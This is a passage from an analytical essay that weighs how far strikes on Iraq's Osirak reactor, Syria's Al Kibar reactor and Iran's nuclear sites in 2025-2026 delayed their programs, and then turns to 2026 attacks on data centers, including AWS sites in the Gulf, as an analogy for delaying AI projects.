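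Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who defected, claimed instead that Saddam directly ordered the scientists in December 1979 to defy the treaty and build a bomb. If that is true, the weapons program already existed when Israel bombed the reactor. But Hamza is a weak witness. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who also defected, called him a professional liar, and the former inspector David Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think that he exaggerated his experiences. Iraq also kept its best nuclear physicist in prison for more than a year after the supposed order, which would be odd if the government were in a hurry to build a bomb.

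The usual evidence that Iraq tried harder after 1981 is the growth in its nuclear program's staff and budget. Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, citing Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza. The journalist Bob Woodward gave a lower figure of 5,000 people, according to +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*. It is unclear whether all 7,000 were strictly scientists, or whether the sums are annual budgets or totals. The larger numbers are also undated. If they describe 1990, they cover nine years in which Iraq had other reasons to want a bomb, above all its war with Iran. The exact growth is therefore uncertain, but even Woodward's figure is more than ten times the original staff.

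The program's progress did not keep pace with its tenfold growth in staff. Iraq first tried to replace the reactor. Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for a new one, but France declined to build it. In 1985 Iraq began Project 182, a secret plan to build its own reactor using pumps and heat exchangers from the ruins of Osirak. It dropped the plan about three years later without getting beyond theoretical studies. According to the Duelfer Report, which American investigators wrote after the 2003 invasion, losing Osirak and failing to replace it led Iraq to move to a more secret enrichment program by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). So the raid caused several years of false starts before Iraq's new effort had a workable plan.

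After that the work went faster. West German companies supplied centrifuge technology, and Iraq bought other specialized equipment from Japan and Yugoslavia. It mined uranium ore and imported more. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, the machinery to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 centrifuges.

### What Iraq might have had by 1991

The Gulf War ended this program. Coalition aircraft bombed what they could find in early 1991, and inspectors later uncovered and dismantled the rest. Kenneth Pollack, who worked on Iraq at the US National Security Council, defended the raid by pointing to this outcome. In his view, Israel only needed to delay Iraq until something else stopped it, and the raid delayed it just long enough.

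Tamsett suggests that the strike might have caused the delay by forcing Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment. Iraq had little experience with enrichment and never overcame the supply and engineering problems. Tamsett also argues that Iraq could have spent the enrichment money on secret plutonium reactors instead. Reiter doubts this, since Iraq probably began its secret reactor only because it had lost Osirak, and never got far with it.

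A better argument for the raid is that Iraq had agreed to let French technicians inspect the site only until 1989. If Osirak had survived, Saddam could have had a working reactor for a year or more before the Gulf War, watched only by visiting IAEA inspectors. By August 1990 he had invaded Kuwait and started a crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards, so he would hardly have respected the safeguards on Osirak.

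Even in this scenario, Iraq would have had little time. About five and a half months passed between the invasion of Kuwait and the start of coalition bombing. In that time Osirak would have made just under 2 kilograms of plutonium at the French rate, or just under 4 at the Israeli rate, too little for a bomb either way. To have enough before the war, Iraq would have had to start cheating earlier, probably before the invasion, when it still had a reason to care what inspectors thought. It would also have needed a weapon design, and Reiter points out that in 1991 Iraqi scientists had not finished designing the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that starts the chain reaction, both of which a plutonium bomb requires.

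The crash program relied on French fuel that the Israeli raid had not destroyed. Iraq planned to use about 50 centrifuges to enrich a stock of 80 percent enriched uranium a little further, then combine it with the French fuel, which was enriched to 93 percent. Some UN inspectors thought this could have given Iraq a device by the middle of 1991. Reiter is skeptical, because Iraq had not yet built the centrifuges. If the inspectors were right, the raid had not affected Iraq's quickest route to a bomb.

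Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994 and that Iraq would then have enough uranium for one bomb. Albright estimated that it would have enough for two by 1995. So 1994 is a reasonable guess for when Iraq could have built a bomb after the raid, if it had not invaded Kuwait. Hamza, one of the more optimistic judges of Iraq's abilities, has said that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid. On these rough dates, the raid gained Israel about four years.

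Israel has claimed a much longer delay. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, gives the official figure as at least a decade, and former prime minister Ehud Barak once suggested as many as 15 years. A ten-year delay would mean that Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb by about 1984, using a reactor that had not yet started in June 1981 and that French technicians staffed every day. A 15-year delay would put the Iraqi bomb in 1979, two years before the strike. These figures make sense only if they include time that Iraq lost to the Gulf War and the inspections that followed. Ford's estimate of at least five to ten years of reprieve is more defensible, but it measures how long Israel was free of the threat, and Israel would have been free of it for some of those years even without the strike.

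If Reiter is right that inspectors would have kept Iraq from making plutonium at Osirak, Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, and perhaps not by 1994, so the raid either caused no delay or sped Iraq up. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons program in 1981, there may have been no bomb to delay. Her evidence is better than Hamza's, and it makes a long delay unlikely. A short one is still possible, because she also finds that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower route, and Saddam might have started a serious program later in the 1980s even without the raid.

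The raid also made Iraq's nuclear work harder for Israel and others to see, because a program that had centered on a French reactor moved to places no inspector visited. Pollack's argument is historically correct, since Iraq never got its bomb, but it is much weaker as advice to someone planning a strike, because Israel could not have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and be attacked by an American-led army.

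### The reactor at Al Kibar

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province, in eastern Syria. Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018. Syria denied that the site had anything to do with nuclear work and soon cleared away the wreckage.

In April 2008, American officials showed reporters their evidence, including photographs from inside the building of a reactor resembling North Korea's at Yongbyon. That reactor is a gas-cooled graphite type, which produces plutonium well and is roughly what Iraq had tried and failed to get from France. The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Koreans had helped to build it. They had only low confidence that it belonged to a wider weapons program, because they had not found a plant for separating plutonium or any work on a bomb. They did suspect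 a military purpose, since the building had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. But the thin evidence for a weapons program had mattered in 2007, when President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb the site.

The IAEA took years to reach a similar view. Its inspectors found traces of uranium on the only visit Syria allowed, in 2008, and Syria then obstructed the investigation. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, as Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) recounts. Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) adds that the agency's board formally found Syria in breach of its obligations that year.

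Most of what is now known about the program came out after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The IAEA had taken samples that year from three places linked to the reactor, and Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that they contained processed uranium. The new government then gave inspectors unrestricted access. In August 2026 they watched excavators uncover cooling equipment at Al Kibar that was consistent with a reactor. The confidential report that followed, described in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), identifies one of the linked sites as a place for processing uranium or making fuel, and another as a store for building materials where Syria also planned to reprocess spent fuel.

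In July 2026 the Syrian government also told the IAEA about an undeclared site, where inspectors found about 73 metric tons of natural uranium metal, most of it already made into fuel rods. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that they had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it. Syria had made the fuel itself, according to *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, described the reactor as almost complete when Israel bombed it and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but said nobody could judge the former government's intentions.

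These discoveries make the case for a weapons purpose stronger than it was in 2008. The biggest gap in the American evidence was the lack of a reprocessing plant, and Syria now appears to have been at least planning one. Nobody has reported finding work on a bomb. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* lists North Korean help with separating plutonium, and possibly with weapons, among the questions still open. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, reports that the IAEA's board declared by consensus in September 2026 that Syria was no longer in breach.

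Syria did not try again, as far as anyone has discovered. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that a few research and storage sites survived the raid but were mostly inactive. Assad's government still had uranium, which it kept hidden for years, and a stock of graphite intended for the reactor, two of the things such a reactor needs most. But it could not easily replace the North Korean builders, because North Korea's role was now public and sending a second team of engineers would have been risky. A new reactor would also have needed a large building and a supply of cooling water, and foreign intelligence agencies were now looking for both.

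There is no known record of Assad's decision, so his reasons can only be inferred. He had publicly denied that the reactor existed, which allowed him to give it up without admitting defeat. He may also have concluded that Israel would bomb the next one. In March 2011 an uprising began that turned into a civil war and left him with more urgent uses for his money and soldiers.

Israel's raid on Al Kibar probably did delay a Syrian bomb. The reactor was nearly ready and might otherwise have been running within a year or so. Syria would then have needed to finish a reprocessing plant and build a weapon, so a bomb in the early 2010s was possible but far from certain. The raid doesn't deserve credit for all the years since, because the civil war might have stopped the program anyway. By 2014 the Islamic State had captured most of the province, and Assad might have lost the reactor, or shut it down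 himself, before it had produced enough plutonium. The danger of having a reactor in a war zone is still a good reason to be glad it was gone.

### Sixteen attacks compared

Iraq and Syria are the two cases people argue about most. After the raid on Al Kibar, Kreps and Fuhrmann began comparing attacks on nuclear facilities to find out whether such attacks generally delay weapons programs. Their 2011 study covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. They included only attacks that a state had authorized against a facility connected to a weapons program in order to delay a bomb. They then examined whether each attack had slowed the program, either by destroying something it needed or indirectly, for instance by scaring off foreign suppliers.

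Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks were less effective. Some missed, and others failed because the attacker did not know where the important facilities were, as happened to the coalition in Iraq in 1991. Their own view fell between the skeptics' pessimism and the advocates' optimism about such attacks.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Osirak and Al Kibar. Their encouraging finding about peacetime strikes therefore rests on these two raids, and anyone who accepts Braut-Hegghammer's history of the Iraqi program has to discount Osirak. Fuhrmann and Kreps give weight to France's refusal to help Iraq after 1981, which did set the program back. But within a few years Iraq found other suppliers, who sold it the centrifuge technology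 that brought it closest to a bomb.

Their other main finding poses a dilemma for governments. The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to a weapon, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. A state close to a bomb has usually spread its work over several sites and trained people who can repeat it, so a strike at that stage adds much less work than it would have earlier. This tends to outweigh the advantage of waiting in the formula for delay, which is that a state with less work left needs a larger increase in effort to cancel a strike. Israel could do the damage it did in Iraq and Syria because each country had put its most important facilities in one place.

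### Why Iraq tried again and Syria did not

Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots who bombed Osirak and later the head of Israeli military intelligence, has written that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its program. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading at best. The objection is right about Iraq, which went on to build a much larger program than the one it lost. Yadlin seems to be right about Syria. Each raid destroyed a single unfinished reactor, so the difference in outcome must be due mostly to the countries themselves and what happened to them afterwards.

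Braut-Hegghammer suggested in her policy brief that the stage of a program matters. A state at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find a seller for the technology. A state that has almost mastered the whole process has invested more, can rebuild sooner and may decide that it needs a deterrent. This is plausible in general, but it fits Iraq and Syria poorly. By her own account, Iraq was at an early stage in 1981, with a research reactor and no organized weapons program. Syria in 2007 had an almost finished plutonium reactor, its own fuel and plans for reprocessing. By this reasoning, Syria should have been more likely than Iraq to continue.

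Money and expertise explain more of the difference between Iraq's and Syria's responses. Iraq had oil revenue, hundreds of trained nuclear scientists and, in prison, a physicist of Jafar's ability. It could also switch to enrichment, and in the 1980s European companies were willing to sell it what it needed. Syria was poorer and depended on North Korea for its reactor, and nobody has found evidence that it had a second route to a bomb. Publicity probably made a difference too. Israel announced the Osirak attack, which humiliated Saddam, but its silence in 2007 gave Assad an excuse to do nothing.

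A country able to build one of the world's largest AI data centers would resemble Iraq in most of these respects. It would have money, its own engineers and probably other places to do the work. If it could not make its own chips, it might rely on a foreign supplier, as Syria did.

Iraq also had more than nine years between the raid and the Gulf War, while Syria had only three and a half between the raid and the uprising against Assad. At the end of 1984, three and a half years after the Osirak raid, France had declined to rebuild the reactor, Project 182 had not begun, and Iraq's secret enrichment program was barely under way. An observer could reasonably have concluded then that Iraq had given up.

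## Strikes on a buried and scattered program: Iran since June 2025

Iranian aircraft bombed Osirak eight months before Israel destroyed it, so Iran's leaders knew how vulnerable an above-ground reactor could be. They later put most of their enrichment underground and spread the supporting work over several cities. Israel and the United States attacked this program in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. The 2025 bombing wrecked all three enrichment plants known to be running. It probably left most of Iran's highly enriched uranium intact, and inspectors have not seen that uranium since.

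### Iran's sites before the war

Natanz, in central Iran, is the country's largest known enrichment site. An Iranian opposition group exposed it in 2002. Iran built its main halls several meters underground and covered them with concrete and earth, enough to stop ordinary bombs but not the heaviest ones. A smaller pilot plant, where Iran first enriched uranium to 60 percent, was above ground.

The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed a second Iranian enrichment plant, Fordow, in September 2009. Iran had built it inside a mountain near Qom, and analysts usually estimate that its halls are 80 to 90 meters underground. It held fewer than 3,000 centrifuges, far fewer than Natanz, but by early 2025 it was producing most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent.

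Iran did the chemical work at Isfahan, where plants turned uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need and could turn enriched gas back into powder or metal. Iran also kept uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent in a tunnel complex there, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

Iran had buried its nuclear program more thoroughly than it had scattered it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 nuclear facilities that Iran had declared in eight places, but 14 of them are power reactors, research reactors, laboratories and a waste store. All the known enrichment took place at Natanz and Fordow, and large-scale conversion took place only at Isfahan.

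Earlier sabotage had encouraged Iran to build underground. In July 2020 an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz, and Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain, at a site Western analysts call Pickaxe Mountain. In April 2021 an attack cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, up from a maximum of 20. In the formula for delay, sabotage had increased both L, the work Iran had to redo, and m, the effort it put in.

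### The zone of immunity

Israeli officials worried for years that Iran would reach a "zone of immunity," the point after which bombing could no longer stop its program. Ehud Barak, then defense minister, popularized the phrase around 2012. He meant that Iran would have enough know-how, equipment and raw material, spread among enough underground sites, that an attack could not stop the project. By that definition, a country could become immune even if aircraft could still reach all of its buildings.

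The zone also depends on who is attacking. Israel had no bomb that could reach Fordow and no aircraft that could carry one. The United States had the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb designed for deeply buried targets, and the B-2 stealth bomber to drop it. Iran would be safe from Israel well before it was safe from the United States. Barak used this to argue for acting soon, while the Obama administration thought it had time for sanctions and talks. A weaker ally has more reason to strike early, when there is less evidence that the target wants a bomb.

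The GBU-57 gave the United States less of an advantage at Fordow than the bomb's size suggests. The US Air Force has said it penetrates about 60 meters before exploding, and hard rock reduces that depth. Fordow's halls were at least 20 meters deeper. American planners compensated by having several bombs dropped in succession on the same two points. They could also count on the centrifuges being fragile, since centrifuges spin so fast that a strong shock can wreck them even if no bomb enters the room.

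### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, with about 200 aircraft in the opening wave. It destroyed the pilot plant at Natanz and the electricity supply to the underground centrifuge halls. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that the sudden loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges. Over the following days Israeli aircraft hit the conversion plant and other buildings at Isfahan, workshops in Tehran and Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

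The United States joined on June 22. Seven B-2s dropped 14 GBU-57s, twelve on Fordow and two on Natanz. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) also gives the total as 14. An American submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, damaging buildings and tunnel entrances. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told senators in a closed briefing that the tunnels there were too deep for the GBU-57. If so, the part of the Isfahan site that held the uranium was already in the American zone of immunity.

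A ceasefire ended the fighting on June 24. By the IAEA's count, the attacks affected seven facilities that contained nuclear material, along with the reactor at Khondab, and left thirteen others unharmed. The remaining declared facility is an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about it on June 12, and inspectors had arranged to visit the next day, when the war began.

### Why some estimates said months and others years

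President Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated the program. He and the White House were adamant about that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). In the following days, official estimates of the setback ranged from a few months to many years.

| Source | Date in 2025 | Setback | What the estimate was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | June 24 | A few months | Resuming work with what had survived |
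| CIA | June 25 | Years | Rebuilding several destroyed facilities |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 25 | Many years | Making weapons, if Iran could not get at its nuclear material |
| Grossi | Late June | Months | Getting a few groups of centrifuges running |
| Pentagon | July 2 | One to two years | The program as a whole |

The leaked American report was a preliminary, low-confidence assessment based on evidence gathered within about a day of the strikes. The White House called it flatly wrong. But these estimates conflict less than they appeared to in the public argument, because a country that needs years to rebuild an industry can still finish one bomb in months.

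Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to make it weapons-grade. If Iran had saved a single linked group of about 170 of its better centrifuges, less than 1 percent of the number it lost, it could use them to turn 60 percent uranium into enough material for one bomb in roughly a month. Starting with natural uranium, the same group would need about six years. The delay from destroying centrifuges therefore depends heavily on whether the enriched uranium survived and whether Iran can recover it.

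The Israeli commission's estimate thus depends mostly on its condition about nuclear material. The CIA's estimate is easier to defend, since nobody expected Iran to rebuild Natanz and Fordow quickly, but it doesn't rule out a small hidden plant. None of the figures covered every step to a usable weapon, since Iran would also have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device around it.

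### Centrifuges

The evidence for a heavy loss of equipment is now strong. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that studies nuclear programs, concluded in September 2025 that the war had put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) quotes the institute's view that the losses left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. Iranian officials have acknowledged that the damage at Natanz and Fordow stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Their admission carries some weight because they had a motive to deny it.

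Satellite images are consistent with that account. Iran does not seem to have tried to put the old plants back into service. In February 2026 the IAEA reported activity at Natanz and Fordow that it could not explain from satellite images, but Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'* (2026) describes little movement at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan a year after the strikes.

The estimate of 22,000 destroyed centrifuges covers only those whose location the IAEA knew. The agency lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges in February 2021, more than four years before the war. Iran could have built more after that date without installing them anywhere inspectors went.

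No one outside Iran knows what is in the plant it declared on June 12, either. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe it is inside the Isfahan tunnels. But in November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material. Iran says the site was attacked but does not say what happened to it. The plant may be an empty hall, or it may be the kind of small facility that would make the surviving uranium dangerous.

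### Uranium

When the war began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and calculated the rest from how the plants had been running. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms at 20 percent and about 6 tonnes at up to 5 percent, which would take more work to turn into weapons material.

The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a possible bomb. About 42 kilograms of 60 percent uranium contain that much, so the stock was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in February 2026 says the agency and Western governments believe most of the stock is intact, though they have not been able to check. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for June 13, 2025, but news reports still present it as current. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium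 Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the agency cannot say how much there is now, what form it is in or where it is.

Much of the uranium was probably in the Isfahan tunnels. Diplomatic sources cited by Israel National News say the bombing hit the entrances but seems to have done limited damage inside. In February 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly coming and going at an entrance and asked to inspect, but Iran refused. Iran could have been removing the uranium, clearing rubble or reinforcing the site.

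Iran may also have moved some of the uranium before the Americans attacked. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi on the first day of the war that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer. Israel believes that Pickaxe Mountain now holds some of the uranium, along with advanced centrifuges, according to Yeung's *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* (2026).

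Bombing is a poor way to get rid of enriched uranium. An explosion can bury the canisters, burst them or make a tunnel too contaminated to enter, but the uranium stays just as enriched. To remove the danger, people on the site have to take the uranium away or dilute it with less enriched uranium. Burial still helps, because Iran would have to dig the canisters out under American and Israeli satellite surveillance, but the delay lasts only until Iran recovers them.

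### What inspectors can no longer see

Iran had been cutting back inspections before the war. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gave the IAEA wider access. On June 12, 2025, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. But inspectors still visited Natanz and Fordow and measured the uranium there, so the estimate for June 13 is precise to a tenth of a kilogram.

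The agency stopped inspections when the bombing began and withdrew its staff by the end of June. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Araghchi agreed on a way to resume inspections in Cairo on September 9. Iran never carried out the agreement and ended it in November, after the agency's board passed another resolution against Iran.

Inspectors have not entered any of the bombed facilities since the war. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to notice within a month if a bomb's worth goes missing, but it has not seen Iran's for almost 18 months. It has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and how much there is. If Iran let inspectors in tomorrow and they found 400 kilograms, they would still have to work out whether the other 40.9 kilograms had leaked from a crushed canister,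 lay under rubble or had been moved to another site.

Iran blames the attackers for the halt in inspections. In November 2026 it told the agency's members that it had no guarantee that the United States would not use inspection results to choose targets, and pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its program. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* also reports the response from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, who accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and cite Grossi's view that no technical obstacle remains.

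Iran's fear is reasonable, since the United States sits on the board that receives the agency's reports and has threatened to attack again, but it is also convenient for a government that may have something to hide. A frightened government and a cheating one would both keep inspectors out, so outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. Before the war, a refusal to admit inspectors to Natanz or Fordow would have been a clear warning, but refusal is now routine and outsiders learn little from it.

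This loss hurts the attackers as well. They need to know where the uranium is to judge whether the first strikes worked and to plan any others. Intelligence agencies may know much more than inspectors do, and Israel's had penetrated Iran deeply. But governments cannot easily share secret intelligence with other countries, while every country on the IAEA's board could see its inspectors' measurements.

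### What the 2026 war changed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026. This war was much larger than the one in 2025 but did less damage to the nuclear sites. The IAEA found from satellite images that the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz had been damaged by early March. Iran reported further attacks at Natanz later that month. The Khondab plant suffered severe damage at the end of March. It makes heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need.

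Iran also reported four attacks on the site of its nuclear power station at Bushehr. The IAEA found damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. The station is a poor source of weapons material, and a stray bomb that hit the reactor while it was running could spread radioactivity around the Gulf.

Reuters does not count any of this as a major strike on Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA's assessment of the program had changed little after three months of a war whose stated aim was to keep Iran from getting a bomb, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* (2026). The known plants were already in ruins, so the attackers had few useful nuclear targets that their bombs could reach.

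The inspectors lost most of the access they had regained because of the second war. Between August 2025 and February 2026, Iran had let them into 12 of its 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The other was a power station in early construction that contained no nuclear material. The agency stopped work again on February 28, and by June inspectors had returned only to Bushehr. In November, Grossi told the board that Bushehr was still the only place they had visited in the previous quarter. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) describes the result as a near-total loss of monitoring.

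The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on September 9, 2026, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The report is unlikely to have much effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because China and Russia opposed the decision and can veto any action by the council. Iran's president said later that month that he would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement. Talks with the United States were deadlocked in November.

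### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran has kept digging. The halls of Pickaxe Mountain, little more than a mile from Natanz, may be as much as 100 meters down, under granite. Cook (2026) reports in *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* that neither the United States nor Israel bombed the site in 2025 or during the months of attacks in 2026. The GBU-57 probably could not destroy it. Iran says no nuclear work is taking place there but has refused to let the IAEA inspect the site.

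In *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, Bermudez (2026) finds more construction at Pickaxe Mountain in 2026 than at any earlier time. Since mid-2025 Iran has fenced the whole site and strengthened several tunnel entrances. In late November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to another buried site, near Behjatabad, about 40 miles from both Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. This site has at least four active tunnel entrances, and surface work began there in December 2025, six months after the first strikes and before the second war. The institute says a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out." Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks it could equally be a missile base, since it resembles others in Iran.

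The United States is also developing ways to strike Pickaxe Mountain, according to a CNN report cited in Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026). President Trump said on November 26 that he would "definitely" hit the mountain if he ordered new attacks, though he added that the United States had not seen much activity there lately. One conservative commentator claimed, without evidence, that the administration was considering using a nuclear weapon against the site. Cook judges this very unlikely, but the fact that it is being discussed shows how few conventional options there are against a site that deep.

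Burying its facilities may not protect Iran permanently, because power, air and equipment still have to come in through a limited number of openings. An attacker who cannot destroy an underground hall may be able to close it for a while by blocking those openings. The closure lasts only until somebody clears them, so the attacker has to keep watching and be willing to strike again.

### Did the strikes buy time?

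The best argument that they did is the uranium Iran would otherwise have made. By the IAEA's figure, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of 60 percent uranium in mid-May 2025, and it was adding about 1.2 kilograms a day, enough for another weapon every five weeks. At that rate it would have made enough for about 15 more by early December 2026. It appears to have made none of this uranium at the bombed plants. Before the war, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would probably need less than a week to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. Iran could hardly do that now without first digging out its stock and moving it to a working plant.

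Defenders of the strikes can add that Iran lost experienced scientists and its main conversion plant, a likely bottleneck in turning enriched uranium gas into metal. They can also point out that Iran has not tested a bomb or announced plans to build one, although two wars have given it strong reasons to want one. If Iran does start again, Israel and the United States have shown twice that they are willing to attack.

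Critics reply that the strikes destroyed what Iran could replace but apparently left most of the uranium in place, which mattered more and had taken years to produce. The strikes also gave Iran a reason to hide it. Defenders of the strikes have the most trouble explaining why the same two governments went to war again after only eight months, with the stated aim of preventing an Iranian bomb. The second war was hard to justify on nuclear grounds unless the first campaign had delayed a bomb very little. Both governments may have had other reasons for the 2026 war, but then it is weak evidence about the nuclear danger either way.

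The two sides also differ on what Iran intended, much as they do about Iraq in 1981. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not revived the weapons program he suspended in 2003. If they were right, Iran was not building a bomb that strikes could delay, and attacking could only make it more likely to decide to build one. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again on June 15, two days after Israel attacked, and a deal might have removed the uranium altogether. But Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have enriched uranium to 60 percent, a level for which it had little civilian use, and it had spent years obstructing the IAEA's inquiries. A government in Israel's position could reasonably think that Iran's ability to finish a bomb within months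 was dangerous enough to justify an attack, whatever Iran had decided so far.

The defenders are right about equipment. Rebuilding an industry with some 22,000 centrifuges would take Iran years even without further strikes, so the strikes have delayed a large arsenal. The time to a first bomb is much less certain. It could be longer than before the war, because the uranium is under rubble and the people who would have to fetch it know they are being watched. It could also be quite short, if Iran saved the uranium and a few hundred centrifuges and has decided to use them. Eighteen months without a bomb cannot settle this, because Iraq had also made little visible progress eighteen months after the Osirak raid.

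Inspectors could resolve much of the uncertainty in a few weeks. If they found nearly all the uranium canisters in the Isfahan tunnels, the strikes would look like a success that an agreement could make permanent. If the canisters were gone, the strikes would have left Iran with a stock of uranium that the IAEA could once measure but that nobody outside the country can now find.

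## What destroying a data center removes and what survives

The attacks on Iran destroyed thousands of centrifuges but apparently left most of the enriched uranium intact. An attack on a data center could similarly destroy the chips while the model's weights survive on a drive elsewhere. There was hardly any evidence about this before 2026, but since March of that year, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine have all attacked data centers with drones or missiles.

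Most of the targets were commercial cloud sites, where companies rent storage and computing over the internet. The attackers wanted to hurt an enemy's economy or armed forces and, as far as anyone knows, were not trying to stop a particular AI project. The attacks are therefore good evidence of how well companies recover data and services, but weaker evidence of how long an AI developer would be delayed. The raids on the Russian company Yandex are the most useful for estimating that delay, because two of the buildings housed machines that Yandex used to train language models.

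### Amazon and Oracle in the Gulf

In early March 2026, soon after its war with the United States and Israel began, Iran directly struck two facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS described structural damage, lost power, and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

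AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate groups of data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, and the whole region went offline. A month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to a Modern War Institute essay by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College. Public reports give little detail about that damage. Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain site again on July 21, this time with missiles, and said it did so because Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that the United States attacked an Iranian data center in response to the Iranian strikes.

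On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three zones in the UAE. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least nine months. But most customers had long since resumed work in other regions by "restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible," according to a company statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

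Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that AWS also admitted the damage exceeded what its services were built to withstand. Engineers had planned for the loss of one zone, a sensible precaution against fires and floods, but an enemy can hit several zones in the same region. The customers who lost data had kept it in one place or in several places close together.

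### Data centers in Russia and Ukraine

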